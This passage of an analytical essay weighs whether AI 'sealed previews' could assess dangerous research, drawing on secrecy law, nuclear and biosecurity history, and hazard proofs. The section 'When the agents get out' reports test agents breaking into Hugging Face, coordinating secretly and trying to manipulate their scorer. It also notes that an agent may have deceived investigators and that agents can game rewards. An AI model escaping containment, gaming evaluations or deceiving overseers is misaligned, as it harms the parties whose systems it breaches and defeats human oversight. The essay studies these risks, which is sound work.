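American law on nuclear weapons already comes close to Popper's position. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". An official has to classify other government information, but Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that nuclear weapons information needs no such act, even if a student derives it independently. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material in producing energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition doesn't mention an author, so it doesn't require the author to be human.

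The best-known case began in 1979, when the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and government employees and used publicly available material to write an article for *The Progressive* on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government sued, arguing that the danger lay in ideas "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The case is the only court test of the doctrine as a way to stop publication. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the case ended without settling the matter. Out of similar caution, Nielsen cut a passage on specific pandemic viruses from the published text of his talk. Everything in it was public, but he saw no good reason to collect the details in one place. Much of an AI scientist system's work is collecting and combining scattered facts.

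Zhang and Henderson think the doctrine may well apply to machine output. A model that gave instructions for a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them from public sources. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might also be born secret if someone could extract such information from them. If a company keeps the weights private and its filters work, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. A sealed preview is an extreme case of a filtered model, since it may store a weapon design but can send out only one word. Zhang and Henderson leave open when the work of an autonomous research system becomes classified, and they want the government to evaluate such systems.

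Federal regulations make the doctrine less automatic than its name suggests. Under the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether information that private persons generate outside a government contract is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the decision. The newsletter Secrecy News identified one use of this power, on the SILEX process for enriching uranium, and a department official later recalled at least one more. SILEX uses lasers, so it falls within the direction that Bostrom gives as an example of research worth forgoing. In a preview, a Secretary would have to either break the seal and read the finding or classify it unseen. She would also have to announce the decision publicly, but according to the copy of the rule at CustomsMobile, the notice need not give details, so it would in effect be a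 bare verdict like the system's own report.

The doctrine gives the relocation objection some legal support, because it applies to a dangerous finding from the moment of creation, even if the finding is never published. The criminal penalties that Zhang and Henderson describe are narrower, applying to people who communicate, receive or tamper with the data while intending to injure the United States or having reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. On that account, an unread weapon design in a sealed machine wouldn't by itself make anyone a criminal. The law also covers only nuclear matters, so it wouldn't apply to a dangerous pathogen or attack software.

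### What erasure removes

Operators who accept that the recipe is dangerous from the start can try to limit how long it exists. To do that, they have to know where it is, and a research run leaves traces in many places.

| Where the finding can sit | What erasure does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Designs, data and draft papers | Overwriting or destroying the disks removes them | Ordinary deletion may leave the contents recoverable |
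| Transcripts of the agents' work | Removes the route to the finding as well as the result | Fragments in error logs and monitoring records |
| The agents' stored memory | Removes notes that later runs could consult | Summaries and search indexes made from the notes |
| Backups | Works only if operators find every copy | Any copy they forget |
| Weights, if operators train a model on the results | Deleting the retrained model and restoring the old one removes what training added | Other copies of the retrained model |

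Engineering can solve some of these problems. The operators could encrypt everything the run writes with a key that exists only inside the system, then destroy the key. This would make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including any forgotten backup. The operators could also forbid training during the run. Reading and writing text don't change a model's weights, so the original model would be the same after the preview as before it.

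Restoring an untouched copy of a model's weights is much safer than trying to remove dangerous knowledge from them. Training spreads what a model learns across an enormous number of parameters, so nobody can simply find and delete one piece of it. Developers can train a model to stop producing certain material, but if the model doesn't produce it when questioned, that is only weak evidence that the material is gone.

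Even a careful operator can show only that she erased the copies she knew about. Trask and colleagues think nobody can fully solve this copy problem. It is worse here because outsiders can't check the archive for missing items without learning what was in it.

### Finding it again

Two of Popper's thought experiments help to show what danger remains even after a perfect erasure. In both, people lose all their machines and everything they have learned. If the libraries survive, civilisation slowly gets going again, but if they are destroyed too, recovery takes many millennia. A preview that keeps its logs is like the world with libraries, because no person knows the recipe but anyone who opens the archive can learn it. Erasing the logs should help enormously, but the preview's machines survive and can work out the recipe again.

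This is the regeneration argument. The agents reached the finding from a model, some software, a copy of the scientific literature and a question. Erasing the record leaves all of these in place, so someone who controls the system can ask again. If one run finds the result with probability q, then n independent runs find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 90 per cent, at least one of two runs will succeed 99 per cent of the time. If q is 10 per cent, 22 runs give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Either way, a thief who steals the system and uses as much computing time as the original operators did has about the same chance of success as they had.

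That is awkward for supporters, because in the decision model a preview had to detect at least about 78 per cent of hazards to be better than abstention. If detecting a hazard means finding the recipe, a thief could probably use any system that meets this standard to recover an erased recipe by repeating the work once. The argument would not apply to a system that recognised danger without working out the recipe, if such a system is possible.

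People can also rediscover secrets. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work, but the sources he had used remained public, and Phillips concluded that almost any intelligent person could do the same. With cases like his and Morland's in mind, Zhang and Henderson suggest that governments might do better to focus on later steps than on the information. Nielsen says the bottleneck for home-made nuclear weapons is fissile material, which a small group of countries still controls fairly well. A dangerous program or a pathogen that needs only common equipment may have no such bottleneck.

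Supporters can use the regeneration argument in their favor. If the system could already produce the recipe on request, writing it down and erasing it added little danger. Critics can reply that the system itself was already the danger. In that case, guarding the records is a distraction, and the operators should have secured the model and its software as soon as the system could make the discovery, whether or not anyone proposed a preview.

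The choice between these conclusions depends largely on who else has a comparable system. If the agents run on a model that anyone can download, outsiders can repeat the preview without breaking into anything, so the run adds little danger and sealing it offers little protection. If only one laboratory has a capable enough system, erasing the records and locking up the model could keep the recipe from everyone else.

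The supporters' version overstates its case, because a capable system finds only what somebody sets it to look for. Nielsen himself says that people will leave most possible technologies unexplored. A recipe that a system could find in a week may therefore never be found if nobody asks the right question, and running the preview means asking it. Operators who erase the findings should erase the question too, though the council members will remember it.

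### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also try to prevent regeneration by keeping the relevant knowledge out of a model's training data. The best example is Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of genetic sequences. Its developers trained it on data from roughly 128,000 genomes but left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to Nielsen, this worked in the sense that the model treats real human viruses as biologically implausible and does extremely badly when prompted to generate one.

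The developers warned that further training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure". Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that anyone could undo the exclusion quickly and easily, since the developers released both the model and the training code. Respectable companies working on gene therapy also have a reason to undo it. His evidence that this would be cheap comes from a different kind of model. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on further training for an open language model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. This makes Nielsen's view of Evo 2 plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

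The same exclusion would defeat the purpose of a preview if it were applied to the models inside. A model that rates human viruses as implausible might well return "clear" for a dangerous line of virology because it couldn't recognise the danger. Exclusion makes more sense for models outside the seal, where it could make a sealed finding harder for other people to rediscover.

Withholding dangerous knowledge may work even better for a sealed preview than it did for Evo 2. Someone who wants to restore the viruses left out of Evo 2's training data can train the model on published sequences. But if a finding existed only inside a preview and the operators have erased it, an outsider would have to discover it again. How hard that is depends on how much of the background is public, and Phillips needed only public sources.

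### When the agents get out

The agents may also leak a finding themselves. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI safety test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the agents collaborated on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages to try to do well in the test. After finding the answers, they kept coordinating and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May.

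Nobody can calculate a leak probability for previews from this, because the report doesn't include the number of comparable tests that passed without a breakout. But it makes a very low figure harder to defend. The decision model's invented figure of 2 per cent assumes a system that mostly stays sealed. At 10 per cent, the preview's advantage over abstention falls from 0.41 to 0.12.

By this account, the agents broke into another company's systems apparently to get a good result in the test, not to publish anything. Research agents in a preview could also have ordinary reasons to reach outside, such as a missing dataset or a shortage of computing power. A single request to an outside database about the thing under study could disclose the finding even if the agent had no interest in disclosing it, so it isn't enough for a designer to ask whether the agents want to leak it.

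Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. She told Axios that only securing test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes. She wants research and common standards aimed at producing models that aren't motivated to cheat. In a preview, an agent clever enough to discover what human experts have missed may also be clever enough to find a gap in the seal, so improving detection may weaken containment. The decision model didn't include this tradeoff, since it let a designer improve one while holding the other fixed.

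Supporters can reasonably reply that a preview works from a local copy of the literature, so its operators could run it on machines with no network connection, which many other uses of AI agents don't allow. That should make an escape much less likely than at a test site with outside connections, though it wouldn't reduce the risk from the people who load the software and service the machines.

The investigation points to a problem that stronger containment won't solve. To find out what had happened, the researchers had to go through the agents' messages and files, as well as 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the break-in. Cotra said they didn't believe this agent had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm it.

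After a suspected breach of a preview, investigators would have to do the same work on transcripts that contain the recipe. If they read the transcripts, they learn the recipe too. If they have other agents read them, they have to trust those agents' answer. And if the operators erased everything when the run ended, the investigators may never learn whether the finding got out.

### Thieves, insiders and the number of sites

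A human thief can steal either the record or the system that produced it. If the regeneration argument is right, the system may be more valuable to the thief, because it could recover the old finding and make new ones. The operators also can't prevent its theft by erasing it unless they are willing to stop running previews.

Insiders are harder to keep out, because somebody has to maintain the seal. An engineer doesn't need to understand a file to copy and sell it. Operators can divide the encryption key so that no single employee can open the archive, and they can require two people to be present whenever anyone touches the machines. But every employee would learn from a "hazard" verdict that the archive contains something valuable. The operators could avoid this by having the system automatically destroy its records before releasing the verdict. Employees would then learn that a recipe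 had existed only after it was gone, but nobody could check the verdict later.

Supporters reply more broadly that a few sealed sites are easier to guard than a research community. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person with access to a dangerous finding has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting it out in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disclosure within a year is then about 63 per cent for 200 researchers in an open field, compared with about 5 per cent for ten custodians at a sealed site.

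The comparison is good if the research would otherwise happen in the open, but weaker if the alternative is not doing the research at all, which needs no custodians. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disclosure by the same ten custodians rises to about 39 per cent, so supporters who rely on this reply should want early erasure rather than a well-guarded archive. The assumption that a custodian is no more likely to leak than an ordinary researcher is also generous, because spies and criminals would know exactly whom to approach.

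The reply also depends on the number of sites staying small. A few governments can control fissile material partly because it is scarce, but anyone who obtains a model and its software can easily copy them. As long as only a handful of organisations can run a preview, guards, divided keys and disconnected machines might protect most of the places where a recipe could appear. Once thousands of laboratories have systems that can do the same work, any of them can rediscover what the sealed site erased.

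## What happened when hazards were created in order to assess them

No sealed preview has a public track record, but governments and companies have several times created a hazard, or planned to create one, in order to judge how serious it was. These cases are only partly comparable to a sealed preview, because people either did the exploring or read the results, but they provide some evidence on the relocation objection.

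### A bomb design from open sources

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons work to design a nuclear bomb. The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, tested whether a small state could design a "credible" weapon from unclassified literature alone. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts were asking which states might follow. A third physicist joined a year after the project began, and one of the first two then left. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has assembled much of what is public about the experiment.

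Managers isolated the physicists from the rest of the laboratory and told them to avoid classified material. The physicists could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's raised eyebrow might have given them a hint. These rules were a kind of seal against information getting in, while secrecy law kept the results from getting out. The "born secret" doctrine would apply to any weapon design the physicists produced, so they held security clearances from the start.

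The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the physicists did not finish their draft report until December 1966. The design was apparently detailed enough that a machine shop could have built it. They did not learn that it would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

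Frank told audiences that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. People without clearances therefore learned little more than a verdict, but officials learned more. Until the summer of 1968, two of the physicists, David Dobson and Robert Selden, toured the weapons laboratories, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies with a briefing in the style of a television news programme. Its final version dropped much of the physics but kept the basic ideas and the reasons for the main decisions. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, also kept a videotape for "qualified viewers". Officials therefore received more than a verdict but less than a recipe, whereas a preview would give them only the verdict.

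The secrecy has largely held. Censors removed most of the design, the main conclusions and the whole bibliography from the public copy of Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), and the Archive's release 58 years later did not restore them. The design probably taught American weapons designers little, since the United States already had working bombs. But the bibliography would have been valuable to an outsider, because it showed which public documents were together enough to produce a design.

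The censorship has been uneven, though. Reviewers cut the choice between two basic types of bomb from one report but left it in another. Decades later, Dobson and Selden also told journalists about some of the open sources they had used. There is no sign that they gave away the design, but they had known it ever since, while Dobson taught college physics and Selden developed weapons. Supporters of a preview want to avoid leaving people with this kind of knowledge for life.

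Outsiders are in much the same position as a council that receives a verdict without reasons. They know that the laboratory declared success, but they can't check the claim, and nobody built the device. The Nuclear Museum calls the results unknown and reports that some experts doubt the designers' confidence. In a heavily redacted critique, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain note that the physicists chose the more difficult type of bomb partly because it was a more appealing problem, whereas a real government might have wanted quick results. AI agents could likewise follow an interesting route and misjudge how hard the easiest one is.

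Even a correct verdict needed qualification. When asked, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American PhD physicists. A sound design was also useless without fissile material. The Archive documents the briefings but not any policy decision that followed from them.

### Biodefence and virus discovery

In biodefence, threat characterisation means investigating what an attacker could do with a pathogen, sometimes by growing or altering it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention leaves some room for this, because it bans agents only in types and quantities that "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" cannot justify (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*). But the convention has no verification system, so other governments largely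 have to trust a country that describes its work as protective.

In *Biodefense Crossing the Line* (2004), the arms control specialists Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel criticised US plans for a new national biodefence centre whose tasks would include modifying agents and studying how to disperse them. They warned that such work could amount to developing weapons in the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would see it that way. The government built the centre anyway. Because much of its work is secret, outsiders can't weigh what it has produced against what defenders have learned.

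A sealed preview would raise the same suspicion. If a government had machines design pathogens in a closed building and announced only that the research was hazardous, other countries could easily mistake the project for a weapons programme. A preview run only on computers would make no organism, which ought to help. But foreign inspectors could confirm this only by examining the site, and the records there would contain instructions for making the pathogens.

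DEEP VZN raised a different problem because the viruses it looked for already existed in nature. The US Agency for International Development launched the programme in 2021, with about $125 million over five years, to find unknown animal viruses and work out which might threaten people. Supporters hoped that the findings would help countries prepare. Critics, including Kevin Esvelt, warned that attackers could also use a public list of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic to choose which ones to make. The agency closed the programme in 2023.

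The critics' argument depends on how much someone can do with a published sequence. Brackmann and colleagues report that researchers in Switzerland reconstructed the virus that causes COVID-19 within 33 days of getting its genetic data. But they add that this ability helps an attacker only if making the pathogen is easier than obtaining a natural sample, or if the attacker wants to alter it.

Closing DEEP VZN was a form of abstention and, as usual with abstention, nobody learns which warnings the programme would have produced. It would have been hard to replace the programme with a sealed version, because vaccine developers need to know which virus to work on.

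### Forty thousand candidate poisons

In 2021, a speaker at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on science and weapons treaties, described an experiment his company had run while preparing for the event. The conference encourages speakers to ask what harm their research could do, and his team had adapted its drug-design model to look for toxic molecules. The model generated about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Urbina and colleagues reported this result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) but withheld the molecules. Brackmann and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that paper, report that the model predicted thousands of the molecules to be more toxic than a well-known nerve agent, which was also in the output.

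People set the goal in this case, but unlike in the Nth Country Experiment, a machine did the searching. The search was so fast that anyone with similar software and the same public data could presumably produce another list in an afternoon, which makes withholding the original less reassuring. The team withheld the list, which is a data hazard in Bostrom's terms, but published the idea of generating one this way, which is an idea hazard.

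*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment demonstrated how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that any particular molecule was toxic, because nobody had made or tested one. Brackmann and colleagues add that methods for making traditional chemical weapons are known and partly published, so an attacker would find them easier to use than a new design.

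Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that simulations are often crude approximations, and that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that earn a reward without achieving its purpose. They would use simulations to filter ideas but not to replace experiments. A search rewarded for predicted toxicity could collect molecules that merely exploit the predictor's errors. A preview that returned "hazard" on such evidence would show that the search was easy to run, but not that each molecule it found was dangerous.

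A verdict without the findings would have preserved most of this experiment's value. Chemists and officials needed to learn that people could easily turn drug-design tools towards harm, and the 40,000 structures would have added little to that warning. But they also needed some context, because a council that heard only that AI drug design was a "hazard" might shut down a useful field when it should instead restrict access to some tools or ask companies to monitor their use.

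### Repairing the checks on DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check whether an order matches something dangerous. Microsoft's Paraphrase Project investigated whether AI-designed proteins could get past this screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) describes how the researchers used computers to generate more than 70,000 variants of proteins of concern. The screening tools missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the tools' developers on a fix, and the improved software caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to work.

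The researchers published the main result but put the sensitive data under tiered access, so people must apply for it and face stricter checks for riskier material. This allows much wider access than a preview does. Approved applicants can use the findings to improve defences, but any of them could also leak the findings.

A verdict of "hazard" alone would have lost most of the benefit. The companies could have learned from it that their screening had a gap, but the developers needed examples of what the screening was missing. Supporters of a preview might suggest that the sealed system repair the software itself and release only the new version. That could work for some digital problems, since people could test the new version on harmless orders. But a repair contains information about what it is meant to catch, and engineers would have to install changes whose purpose nobody could fully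 explain to them.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who explored | What they produced or planned | Who saw the findings | What the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Three physicists | A detailed bomb design | The designers, reviewers and, in part, cleared officials | That open sources were enough | Secret briefings |
| Threat characterisation | Government scientists | Assessments that may involve making an agent | Mostly government staff | Outlines of the work | Warnings about the weapons treaty |
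| DEEP VZN | Virus researchers | Planned findings on which animal viruses threaten people | Researchers and governments, under the plan | The programme's aims | Early closure |
| Urbina and colleagues | A drug-design model and its operators | About 40,000 predicted toxic molecules | The research team | The speed, the count and the general idea | A warning about drug-design tools |
| Paraphrase Project | Protein-design models and their operators | More than 70,000 protein variants | Researchers, screening developers and approved applicants | The main results | Better screening |

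The relocation objection accurately describes much of this record. Livermore's physicists produced a weapon design to learn whether they could, and the two AI projects generated large collections of potentially harmful designs. The work did not require anyone to build a bomb or synthesise a poison, but it produced files that someone then had to guard.

How much new danger this created depended on what other people could already do. Outsiders could already use the design tools in the Paraphrase Project, so leaving the screening untested would have left the gap open to anyone who found it. The decision model's argument about rivals who will explore anyway is strong here, but it applies less well to DEEP VZN, which might have found viruses that nobody else was looking for.

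The record also supports the claim that people can publish a conclusion while withholding the details. Livermore's design has stayed out of the public record for more than half a century, and Urbina's team could publish its warning without revealing its molecules. But neither example establishes how likely a leak is, because an unnoticed theft would look exactly like successful secrecy, and secret assessments that went badly may never have become public.

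The cases also do not test the main promise of a preview, because people saw the findings in every case that went ahead. Frank could judge the bomb design because he already knew how to design bombs. The screening developers could make repairs because they had examples to work from. No council had to stop a promising field because of an unexplained warning from a machine. The assessors were also working close to dangers they already understood, such as nuclear bombs, nerve agents and harmful proteins, so their success is little evidence of whether a system would recognise something as surprising as Bostrom's black ball.

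### American rules for research on a computer

An American institution could preview much biological research without breaking the federal government's main policy on dangerous experiments if the work stayed on a computer. Even before the recent overhaul of federal policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) covered in silico work only in voluntary guidance. The guidance encouraged institutions to assess computational research that could directly enable the design of a new agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen, decide whether the work should proceed, and plan how to share the results. The policy also left virus surveillance, sequencing and basic characterisation out of its strictest category in most cases, as long as researchers did not enhance the virus.

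That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. An executive order issued the day before gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, came more than ten months after that deadline. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives its release date as 28 July.

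*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work with a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible. Purely computational research is exempt, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a foreign country on a government list. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent resulting from the computational work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) interprets the exemption the same way.

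A federally funded preview could therefore design a pathogen on a computer without breaching this policy's prohibition, but it could well lose its funding if it had a robotic laboratory make the pathogen inside the sealed system. This encourages designers to build previews that only predict whether research is dangerous.

The policy's definition of serious harm to society includes information hazards, and researchers must consider informational risks when they classify a proposal. But the prohibition exempts the computation that could produce the recipe, so anyone who accepts the relocation objection will think that oversight starts too late. The policy leaves some room for change, since the White House science office must convene a group to monitor AI in biology, including in silico research.

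A verdict without reasons would fit poorly into the new review process. If a project might turn into prohibited research, an independent body must review a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A sealed preview could flag the project for review but could not supply the assessment. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies define objective criteria to help experts and AI systems carry out such reviews. A preview's assessor could also use those criteria to decide what counts as a hazard, at least for the kinds of danger the policy names.

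The government has placed firmer controls on turning a computer file into physical DNA. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify the screening software and try to defeat it, much as the Paraphrase Project did. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

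If a biological design leaked from a preview, this screening might still stop someone from turning it into an organism, but no similar check would stop someone from using leaked attack software.

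## Whether a hazard can be judged without producing it

The relocation objection assumes that the agents must work out a dangerous result before they can report it. If they could tell that a direction was hazardous without producing a recipe, both that objection and the regeneration argument would be much weaker. But the case for a preview might also be weaker, because if reasoning alone can reveal a hazard, people may not need to send agents to explore the direction.

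### A winning strategy that nobody has to find

Mathematicians regularly prove that something exists without finding it. One example comes from Hex, a board game in which two players, Red and Blue, take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Players can't move stones after placing them.

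Hex cannot end in a draw. When the board is full, the red stones connected to one of Red's sides either reach Red's other side or they don't. If they do, Red has won. If they don't, the blue stones along their boundary form a chain between Blue's two sides, and Blue has won. The game is also finite, and both players always see the whole board. In any such game without draws, one player must have a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing moves that guarantees a win whatever the opponent plays.

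If the second player had the winning strategy, the first player could steal it. She puts her first stone anywhere, ignores it, and from then on answers her opponent as if she were the second player, which works because the board looks the same from both sides. If the strategy ever requires a cell she has already filled, she puts a stone anywhere else. The extra stone can't hurt her, because it never breaks her chain. She would therefore win too, but two players can't both win, so the first player must have the winning strategy.

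In 1952, John Nash wrote up a proof that the first player can always win at Hex, but the proof doesn't show which moves to make. By 2013, researchers had used computers to work out which openings win on every board up to 9 by 9. The standard board allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ positions, far too many for a computer to check one by one. If "the first player can win" were a hazard, a machine could report it truthfully without having a winning strategy to leak.

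Number theory has a more practical example. If n is a prime number other than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run this kind of test in a moment on a number hundreds of digits long, even if nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time.

It is therefore logically possible to judge that a hazard exists without finding out how to produce it. But both proofs depend on exact and complete rules, and the Hex proof also needs a symmetrical board and the fact that an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. A research council asking about virology has no comparable rules or properties to rely on.

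### Why "clear" is harder to establish than "hazard"

To establish "hazard", the agents need one dangerous result. To establish "clear", they have to rule out every dangerous result that the direction could yield. If D is everything a research direction could produce, the two verdicts mean:

- Hazard: at least one x in D is dangerous.
- Clear: no x in D is dangerous.

The easiest way to prove that a research direction is dangerous is to produce an example, but the example usually shows how to cause the harm. A program that successfully attacks a piece of software proves that the software is vulnerable, and anyone who has the program can use it. No single example can prove that a direction is safe. If agents try 10,000 designs and find nothing dangerous, they can extend that result to the rest of the direction only if they have some reason to think the designs they tried are representative.

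With the decision model's invented rates of 90 per cent for detection and 10 per cent for false alarms, a "clear" lowers the chance of a hazard from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the real detection rate is only 50 per cent, the chance falls only to about 1.1 per cent. An empty search doesn't reveal which detection rate is right.

The "hazard" verdicts are less reliable. Only about 16 per cent of them would be correct, because harmless directions are so common that false alarms outnumber real ones. Suppose the assessor returns "hazard" only when the agents have produced a complete recipe that survives testing, and that this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent without lowering the detection rate. About 95 per cent of the "hazard" verdicts would then be correct. Exploration is therefore most conclusive when it has already created the danger that the council wanted to avoid.

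A designer could tell the agents to stop at the first strong warning sign, before they have a full recipe. This would leave less to steal, but it would bring back many of the false alarms, so the council would give up more harmless research. That trade would be easy to accept if the council stood to lose a minor technique, but very hard if it stood to lose nuclear physics.

### A bound on burning the atmosphere

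An argument can sometimes establish a limit that covers cases nobody has examined, which a search can't do. Physicists needed such an argument during the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of them worried that a nuclear explosion would heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, called this "the ultimate catastrophe", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Nobody could test this safely, because a positive result would have killed everyone.

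In 1946, after the first bombs but before any thermonuclear ones, the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the relevant calculations in a report. They treated the question as an energy budget. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gains come from fusion. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The report compares the two with a safety factor:

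safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the safety factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out however it starts.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. In their worst case, any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would react. They assigned each reaction a deliberately high energy release of 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and assumed all of it stayed where it was released.

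Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. They found only one feature disquieting, which was how quickly the safety factor fell as the temperature rose. It reached about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which is over a hundred billion degrees. By their figures, heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature would take the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split about one kilogram. In a larger ball of air, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

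The physicists' energy budget supports a "clear" verdict much better than any search could have. If they had simulated a thousand bomb designs, they would have learned only about those designs, but the energy budget also applies to bombs that nobody has drawn. The calculation also created no recipe, because it only shows that something can't happen.

They still ended the report by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction which died out within a few hundred metres could still contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. A council that asked only whether the atmosphere would ignite would have been told "clear" and not learned of this danger. Such a bound also covers only the reactions that its makers know to include. Nielsen points out, for example, that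 physicists got the nitrogen calculation right but the lithium one for Castle Bravo wrong.

The method worked because energy is conserved, so one calculation could cover every possible bomb. No similar quantity obviously limits what a virus or a piece of software could do.

### A warning about an organism that doesn't exist

Mirror bacteria are the best modern example of a hazard judged by argument. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and they only work with partners of the correct form. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to how her left glove won't fit her right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution couldn't produce one from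 existing life, but scientists might eventually make one, and a few had made this a long-term goal.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody should create mirror life. They reached this view without an organism to study, and estimated that the ability to create one was at least a decade away. They published a 300-page technical report to accompany the article.

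Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium would function just like the ordinary bacterium it copied if its nutrients had no handedness or had the reversed form. Some common bacteria already grow well on nutrients without handedness, which are plentiful in nature, so a mirror bacterium could plausibly survive outside a laboratory. Immune systems, however, rely heavily on the shapes of handed molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins didn't reliably trigger important responses such as the production of antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria also couldn't infect a mirror version. The paper concludes that such an organism might infect a very wide range of hosts and spread like an invasive species with few predators.

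As in the Hex proof, symmetry shows that something would work without anyone having to build it, but here the conclusion is much less certain than a proof. Adamala and colleagues, most of whom started out sceptical, say that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across many species, including humans, and describe their analysis as necessarily uncertain. They argue that people should not create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse likewise write that the risks are uncertain but that it is best not to find out.

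This is a low standard for a "hazard" verdict, but it is reasonable here because the world loses little by forgoing mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but Adamala and colleagues think that chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. Some of them later repeated in Think Global Health that the potential benefits don't outweigh the dangers. If governments applied the same standard to fields with large benefits and no good substitute, they would stop much valuable research, because researchers cannot rule out a hazard in many fields.

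Because they published their reasons, they could also specify which research should stop. They recommend against making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but want research on individual mirror molecules and most work on synthetic cells to continue. They also suggest studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which would test part of their argument without making a mirror organism. A one-word verdict couldn't have included these recommendations. Nielsen reports that many scientists who had been working on elements of mirror life publicly abandoned that work.

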